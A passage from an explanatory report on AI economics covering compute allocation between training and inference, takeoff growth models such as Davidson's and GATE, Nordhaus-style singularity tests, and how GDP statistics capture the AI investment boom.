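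The value of 0.5 for b has some support. A 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson for Epoch AI found that running a language model once usually takes close to the square root of the compute used to train it. The value of a is an assumption, but the formula depends on the difference a − b, which researchers can estimate from how much extra training reduces running compute. Erdil and Besiroglu put the difference at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds that a company that cuts training compute to a tenth needs about 25 times as much running compute, which implies a difference of 1.4.

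| a − b | Best training share (percent) | Effective labor when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 2.8× |
| 1 | 50 | 4× |
| 1.4 | 58 | 5.3× |

### Why the two costs should be similar

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same formula by minimizing total compute. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train models and 100 to run them, and a − b is 1. It could use 10 units for each without losing performance, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20. One use should get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if a − b is above 10 or below 0.1, and the evidence supports neither.

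A rough estimate for OpenAI fits this. The company generated about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took about 10 trillion tokens, each needing about three times as much compute as a generated token, so training used as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. This assumes that all of OpenAI's models need the same compute per token and that the company does one training run a year.

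Villalobos and Atkinson's review, however, says that running a model over its lifetime often costs far more than training it. One possible reason is that developers have already used every known method of reducing the compute needed to run a model. They may also underestimate how popular a model will be. Epoch AI adds that companies pay for the compute to run a model after they pay for the compute to train it, when compute is cheaper, so they can afford more of it.

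The formula also leaves out customer demand. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) note that larger training runs reliably improve models, but it is unclear whether the extra revenue covers the cost. A company that already satisfies its customers may earn little extra from a model that is twice as good.

### Hyperbolic growth without new ideas

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate increasing returns with an economy where AI workers make computer chips. Half of the chips train AI and half run it, all output goes into more chips, and nothing wears out. The difference a − b is 1, so the output of a running chip is proportional to all the training so far. If the number of chips initially grows at a rate of 50 percent a year, there are 1.9 times as many after one year, 6.3 times after two and about 400 times after three. In the equations, the number becomes infinite after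 3.14 years.

Growth in this example is hyperbolic, although nobody discovers anything. In the models of earlier sections, hyperbolic growth usually required automated research or learning from production. Here a bigger training run plays the same role as a new idea, because it improves every copy of the model.

However well a model is trained, producing a word must take some minimum number of operations, so more training eventually stops reducing the compute needed to run it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns to last only for some number of doublings. They also hold prices constant, though much more AI output would make each unit less valuable.

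### Models that go out of date

A trained model stays useful until a better one replaces it, so the best share for training applies to all the compute a company has over the model's lifetime. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a year and replaces its model every two years. If the best share is one third, it spends 67 of its 200 units on training. If competition forces it to replace the model every year, the best share is still one third, but the company can spend only 33 units on each model, and each unit of running compute does 29 percent less work.

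### Longer reasoning instead of more training

A model can also do better by using more compute when it runs, for example by reasoning in more steps or by writing many answers and keeping the best one. How well this replaces training depends on how easy the answers are to check. According to Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, when checking is easy, a millionfold increase in running compute can make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. When checking is hard, the method can make up for only about a tenfold cut, and doing so takes 28 times as much running compute.

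Longer reasoning suits difficult tasks that come up rarely. Suppose a company could make its model good enough for a task either by spending 90 more units of compute on training or by letting the model reason ten times as long. If the task now takes 1 unit of running compute in total, longer reasoning adds only 9 units and is the better choice. If it takes 100 units, longer reasoning adds 900, so more training is better.

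MIRI finds that the gains from longer reasoning level off, and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of running compute. The best performance therefore still requires compute for both training and running.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Experiments are a third use of compute, and an earlier section covered how they could hold back research. OpenAI's research and development used about $5 billion of compute in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If experiments took 90 percent of the 2024 figure, as in the earlier estimate, final training runs cost about $500 million. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more.

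The cost of a final training run is an estimate that depends partly on how close chips come to their peak speed. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 15 to 35 percent of it in most training, and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The same run costs more than twice as much at 15 percent as at 35 percent.

The simple model does not easily explain why experiments would use nine times as much compute as training. If quality also rose with experimental compute to the power e, the best split of compute between experiments, training and running would be e : (a − b) : 1. With a − b at 0.5, the ninefold ratio would require e to be 4.5, and doubling all compute would then multiply effective labor by 64. A more plausible explanation is that experimental results stay useful beyond any one model, so companies are also investing in later generations. Making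 use of those results still takes training compute, especially if new algorithms help large models the most, as some of the evidence in an earlier section suggests.

Outsiders know little about how other companies divide their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the largest gaps in the data, and ask AI developers to publish how much they spend on staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

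### Restrepo's split between science and production

An entire economy faces a similar choice. In Restrepo's model of automated science, compute used for science improves technology, which makes all the compute used for production more valuable. The best long-run share for science is

g / (β × ρ + (1 + β) × η × g),

where g is the growth rate of compute, β is the fishing-out exponent, and ρ and η are the discount rate and the preference for smooth consumption from the earlier discussion of saving.

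If compute grows by 30 percent a year, β is 3, the discount rate ρ is 3 percent and η is 1, the share is 0.3 / (0.09 + 1.2), or 23 percent. If ρ were zero, it would be 25 percent. The simple formula for training also gives 25 percent if a − b equals 1/β, because technology in Restrepo's model rises as science compute to the power 1/β.

Science's share depends heavily on η and β. If η is 2, people care less about being even richer later, and science gets only 12 percent. If β is 0.2, which matches the high estimate of research returns for computer chips, science gets 82 percent.

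As long as science and production each get a constant share of compute, the split doesn't change long-run growth, which stays at the 40 percent given earlier for a β of 3. The split affects only the size of the economy at each date. But growth would be 30 percent if all compute went to production and 10 percent if it all went to science. An economy that starts with little technology for its amount of compute should give science more than 23 percent of compute at first and reduce that share over time.

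### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a simulation of how AI investment, chips and software could develop together during a "takeoff," the transition from AI with little economic effect to AI that can do all work. Cunningham and colleagues describe the simulation as an early formal model of takeoff.

The model is called compute-centric because training compute determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's median estimate was that AI able to do every task would take 10^36 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. The speed of the takeoff depends on the "FLOP gap," which is how much more training compute that AI needs than AI that starts to affect the economy significantly. If training compute, adjusted for better software, grew tenfold a year, a hundredfold gap would take two years to cross and a millionfold gap six.

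### GATE: from investment to digital workers

The most detailed successor is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI describe in *GATE* (2025). This three-module model uses Davidson's FLOP gap and several of his estimates, and adds a standard model of saving and investment. An imaginary planner runs the world economy to give people the most valuable consumption over time, dividing output between consumption and investment, compute between training and running AI, and people among tasks.

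**AI development.** Money can buy chips or fund research on better chips or better software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs improve only chips bought later. Both kinds of research follow the equation from the section on ideas, with spending as the measure of research effort. By default, the ratio of λ to the fishing-out exponent is 1.8 for chips and 0.44 for software. Progress slows toward a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times today's level for chips and 10,000 times for software.

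Chips wear out or fail at 30 percent a year, and building them in a hurry is expensive. The default values imply the following costs:

| New chips per year, relative to the existing stock | Cost relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 30% (just replaces wear) | 2.3× |
| 100% | 10× |
| 150% | 21× |

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the last row. Yet buyers paid far less than 21 times the normal price, and compute became cheaper. This default therefore looks too harsh, at least while AI chips are a small part of the economy.

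The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the size of the largest training run, measured in operations and adjusted for better software. At the start of 2025, the largest run had 5 × 10^25 operations, and AI could do 10 percent of tasks. Although longer reasoning can make a model as capable as one with about 300 times the training, the largest run still has to grow about 200-fold before AI can do more tasks. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percent of all tasks, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 operations. This final threshold is a guess based on biology, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

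As in the previous section, the number of "digital workers" is the running compute divided by the compute needed to match one person, but here each task has its own requirement. Matching one person takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. With the 10^28 operations a year available at the start, AI could do the work of about 300 million people at a task halfway up this scale, but only 10,000 at the hardest task, even if it were capable of doing it. If the largest model has had only a tenth of the training a task calls for, running the task takes 100 times as much compute.

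The planner therefore trains models to make new tasks possible and reduce the compute that hard tasks need, and runs models to add workers to the tasks AI can already do. Unlike in the simple formula, the best share of compute for training is not fixed. Tasks are gross complements, so adding workers to the same tasks brings diminishing returns, which raises the value of training.

**The wider economy.** Human and digital labor on all tasks combines with ordinary capital in a Cobb-Douglas function with a capital exponent of 0.35. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, based on economy-wide studies that give values from 0.45 to 0.87. By default, people move freely to the tasks that AI can't do, there are no fixed factors such as land, and technology outside AI never improves.

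### Why growth speeds up before full automation

At an elasticity of 0.6, the tasks left to people limit the economy less than one might expect. The table shows how far labor input can rise above its level without automation if unlimited digital workers can do the automated tasks.

| Tasks automated | People move to other tasks | People can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 5.8× | 2.9× |
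| 70% | 21× | 6.4× |
| 90% | 345× | 35× |

These ceilings rise quickly, so an economy that automates 20 percent more of its tasks within a few years can grow very fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in the default simulation growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a wider range for growth during automation, from 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year.

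Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how hard it was to slow growth in the model. They added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks, and nobody can change jobs. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The first obstacle is harsher than it needs to be because, according to the model's documentation, also by Epoch AI, it lowers the benefit to society as well as to the company.

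The elasticity of substitution between tasks still matters a lot. At the lowest value users can choose, about 0.17, automating half of all tasks raises labor input at most 2.3-fold instead of 5.8-fold. The training requirement and the FLOP gap mainly determine when growth speeds up and how suddenly.

GATE leaves out limits that were important in earlier sections. A digital worker can do physical jobs without a robot, and production needs no land unless the user adds it. Once AI can do everything, growth approaches AK growth. It can't become hyperbolic, because the model assumes that general technology is constant. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues explain that if technology improved, future consumption would often be infinite, and the planner couldn't compare plans. GATE therefore can't help settle whether automated research would lead to a singularity.

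### The missing $25 trillion

In the default simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By the end of that year, companies were actually buying AI chips at a rate of roughly $240 billion a year. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so achieving full automation even one year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Because rapid expansion is so expensive in the model, most of the hardware spending would go toward the extra cost of building quickly rather than the chips themselves.

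Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend less than in the simulation, including fear of regulation or taxes and doubts about automating physical work. Adding investor uncertainty and the limited rewards for research to the simulation lowers investment only to 15 percent of world output. They admit they can't identify the main cause, but treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good evidence that the model is wrong, because investors have strong reasons to look for returns this large. Potlogea and Ho also consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

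Epoch AI warns against reading the results as precise predictions. Simulations like this are better for comparing assumptions, such as whether job changes or the elasticity between tasks matters more. Forecasts from different models can differ widely. RAND, a US policy research organization, ran many simulations with randomly drawn inputs and found that annual growth would average 3.8 percentage points higher with fully autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people. RAND treats this figure as an upper bound.

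### Criticism from both sides

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of the outside experts Epoch AI asked to review GATE, found it far too conservative. Even the settings meant to represent very fast progress gave a slower takeoff than Greenblatt's median forecast. Greenblatt's main objection was that the model effectively leaves out superhuman AI, which might speed up research or find faster ways to build chip factories. The model also includes no compute for experiments, although Greenblatt believed that research used more compute than either training models or running them for useful work. Greenblatt still thought GATE was better than Davidson's model at showing how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories.

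The economist Ben Golub admired the GATE model but questioned its fixed elasticity between tasks. He argued that AI makes experienced professionals more valuable when it does routine work for them, but that later AI might supervise or replace them. He also disliked the idea of accumulating labor, since an economy accumulates software and chips, and can switch digital workers on and off. The GATE paper defends the term as a simple way to stress that AI could eventually replace people in every task, and lists the fixed elasticity among the model's limitations.

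Golub also asked why a larger model should be cheaper to use, when companies charge more per token for their largest models. The simple formula suggests that a larger model can be cheaper because, although each step costs more, it may need far fewer steps or attempts. If it costs twice as much per step and needs a quarter of the steps, the finished task costs half as much.

Potlogea and Ho reply that skeptics find GATE too aggressive, for example because it leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers find it too cautious. They conclude that neither side is justified in being confident. But errors in opposite directions don't have to cancel out, and GATE can't represent the fastest scenario well enough to test it. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that in GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew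 by more than 1,000 percent. Greenblatt and others have in mind a software explosion inside AI companies, which could begin while the rest of the economy was still growing at its normal rate.

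## What national accounts show so far

GDP would be slow to reflect a software explosion that began inside AI companies. But the growth models predict other changes that official statistics could detect. If machines become good enough substitutes for people, output should grow faster, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Computers and software should make up more of the capital stock. Because this kind of growth depends on machines that build machines, capital goods should take less and less human labor to make.

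### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned predictions like these into six tests. A "singularity" here means growth of more than 20 percent a year, not an infinite quantity. Nordhaus first ran the tests on US data up to about 2015:

| Prediction | Data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one | Close to one, and too uncertain to tell which side | Ambiguous |
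| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property, though computers' share fell recently | Positive |
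| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test checks whether official statistics miss the gains. If statisticians underestimated how much better computers had become, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same inputs.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive results suggested a distant date. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The test of information capital gave a date more than a century away.

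The date of 2100 comes from extending a straight line, which is a poor guide to a process that could speed up. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25, capital's share of income takes 90 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent when effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, but 18 years when it grows by 50 percent. The forecast therefore depends on the disputed assumption that the stock of machines won't start to grow faster.

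Trammell and Korinek report that updating Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 doesn't change its conclusions. They also see little sign of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a newer version of the tests, follows 12 indicators and had found "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 1, 2026.

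| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labor productivity and total factor productivity; energy use; two measures of how much labor it takes to make goods |

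The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because both belong to indicators that were continuing older trends. The Lab simulates where each indicator might be now if it had behaved as it did before 2020. It rates the evidence as strong if the actual value is in the top 5 percent of simulations, and mild if it is in the next 15 percent. But the simulations assume that any earlier trend stopped in 2010, so an old trend that continues also counts as evidence. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus looked at it, and Trammell and Korinek think other forces can easily explain the increase.

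The Lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, two of them because good data are hard to get. The third, the ratio of capital to output, could rise or fall if growth sped up, so a falling ratio is weak evidence against fast growth. For example, if an economy saves 20 percent of its output, grows by 3 percent a year and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, its capital settles at 2.5 times yearly output. If it instead saved 50 percent and grew by 30 percent, with the same rate of wear, its capital would settle at only 1.4 times output.

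Of the Lab's additions, the network-adjusted capital share is the most relevant to machines that build machines. It measures how much of a product's price goes to capital owners along the whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a robot for $100. It pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $50 on parts, and the parts maker pays 60 percent of its revenue to workers. Workers along the chain receive $50, so the network-adjusted capital share is 50 percent. If the robot factory replaced all its own workers with machines, the share would rise only to 70 percent, because the parts maker would still pay its workers $30. The share would reach 100 percent only if machines could make more machines without any human labor.

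The labor share in the US computer and electronics industry has been very stable at around 50 percent, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Imas and Trammell. This industry, which makes AI hardware, therefore depends on human labor about as much as before.

### How well machines replace labor today

Most direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below one. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review with an average estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Nordhaus's estimate is higher, but it doesn't show that machines are gross substitutes for labor, meaning that the elasticity is above one. Machines would have to be gross substitutes to drive growth on their own. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that they already are, but Trammell and Korinek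 reply that growth should then be accelerating.

Spending on computers fits the lower estimates. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power multiplied over that time, so its price must have fallen even faster than its quantity rose. This happens when an input can only partly replace others. The AI boom may be changing the pattern, since the Lab finds that information equipment's share of business equipment has recently returned to its early-2000s level.

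All of these estimates come from periods when machines could do only some jobs. A machine that could do every job would change the elasticity, so although low past values are good evidence about today's economy, they are a poor guide to the effects of such machines.

### How automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their accounting, production consists of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Firms automate a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. Switching brings no immediate gain because the costs are equal at that point, but gains follow as machines keep improving faster than people.

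Applying this to US data requires an estimate of the share of tasks that machines have taken over. The estimate comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

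Productivity at automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than at tasks done by people. The gap was at least 3.2 points in agriculture and 9.5 in computers and electronics. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth through 2023.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation, and also on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3:

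| Assumption | Minimum gap, private business (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.6 |
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Automation at half the estimated rate | 0.1 |

If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap would almost disappear. The estimate has also changed between drafts. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put a similar gap at 5 points or more.

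### Why unlimited AI workers might add little

With an elasticity of 0.3, tasks are strong gross complements, so the tasks machines can't do limit how much the rest can add to output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity between tasks, output is multiplied by

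(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and they assume that all work done with the mind makes up a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited supply of AI workers for every mental task would raise output by less than 20 percent.

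That figure leaves out what the displaced people would do next. If half of all workers do mental work and they all moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would have twice as many workers. If the machines used for those tasks also doubled, output would be about 2.4 times its original level. This larger increase could follow after years of retraining and investment, so the smaller figure describes the immediate effect.

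### Growth projections

Jones and Tonetti also project future growth for two rates of progress. In their model, automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation.

If machines continue to improve as they have across the private business sector, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

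The slower projection is close to the threshold for an explosion. By their approximate formula, in the case where the tasks left to people dwindle but never quite disappear, growth eventually explodes if

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3 > 1.

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if this rate is above 1.75 percent. In the slower projection the rate is 1.7 percent, so growth doesn't explode, but it eventually reaches 19 percent a year, long after 2075. With half the automation rate, long-run growth would be only about 1.3 percent. ChatGPT's estimates of past automation therefore largely determine whether the model predicts slow growth, very fast growth or an explosion. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to those estimates, as long as automation doesn't speed up sharply.

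*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that it might, and that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so AI can't improve itself separately from the rest of the economy. And it relies on decades of data from before the recent advances.

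Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. But machines in the model already accumulate and can fully replace people at automated tasks. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or do the same tasks more cheaply. The disagreement is mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that once no essential task needs a person, it no longer matters how strongly those tasks used to hold back growth. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a later draft by Jones and Tonetti. The post notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent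 AI. That is a fair objection to treating the historical rate as a limit, but it isn't evidence that robots will be ready by 2030.

### The AI boom in GDP

US investment in computing equipment has reached about $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). But GDP subtracts imports, because other countries produced them. Net imports of computing equipment have risen by almost as much as investment, so in official figures the boom adds almost nothing to GDP.

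Investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to a calculation by Harvard economist Jason Furman reported in Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half*. That figure counts everything companies spent on this equipment and software, including imports.

But some of those imports contain American work. Suppose Nvidia pays a foreign factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad for $40,000 to a server maker, which sells it on to a US data center for $50,000. GDP includes $50,000 of investment minus $50,000 of imports, for a total of zero. It should also include, as an export, the $30,000 that Nvidia added by designing the chip. But the chip was never shipped out of the United States, so customs records don't show an export.

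Epoch AI estimates that this gap led official figures to understate US growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points. If Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace, the error could reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

GDP also misses most improvements in AI itself. It includes what customers spend on AI, but each dollar buys more computing as chips improve, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) explains. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) summarizes an attempt by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey to adjust for this. They put the US AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimate that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year.

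Such a number doesn't mean that explosive growth is going unmeasured. Much of AI's output is an input for other businesses, so large benefits should eventually show up as higher productivity in those businesses, as in Nordhaus's last test. The Lab finds no break in productivity growth so far, and Trammell and Korinek cite research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) that found only modest productivity gains from language models. The investment boom is better evidence of companies' expectations for AI workers than of those workers' current output.

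### Which signs would come early

National accounts can't rule out a rapid change once machines pass some threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will. Trammell and Korinek add that, in theory, ordinary economic data would give little warning if growth took off because AI automated research.

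A self-reproducing robot sector could also go unnoticed in GDP figures for years. Suppose it starts at 0.01 percent of US output, or about $3 billion a year, and grows by 80 percent a year, compounded continuously. After about six years, it would add one percentage point to GDP growth, an increase that is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year, and three years later it would add ten points.

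The network-adjusted capital share of robots and their parts should rise well before that, because it measures how close machines are to reproducing without people. It would have to rise throughout the supply chain, not just in final assembly. But a small robot industry could be hard to see within a broad category such as machinery, and the most detailed US input-output tables still cover only 2017.

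Interest rates could move even earlier, because they depend on what people expect. Under the saving condition given earlier, with η at 2, if people expect growth to be one percentage point higher over the next decade, the real interest rate should rise by two points. The Lab finds that ten-year real rates are high but not clearly outside their historical range. Savers therefore don't seem to expect explosive growth within the decade, though they could be wrong. Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

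Investment in computers and electricity generation should also rise before output does, because AI workers need chips and power before they can produce anything. Both have risen somewhat, but a data center boom would raise them even if AI replaced few workers. The evidence would be stronger if labor's share in the production of chips, robots and power equipment were also falling, but it has not yet begun to fall in electronics.
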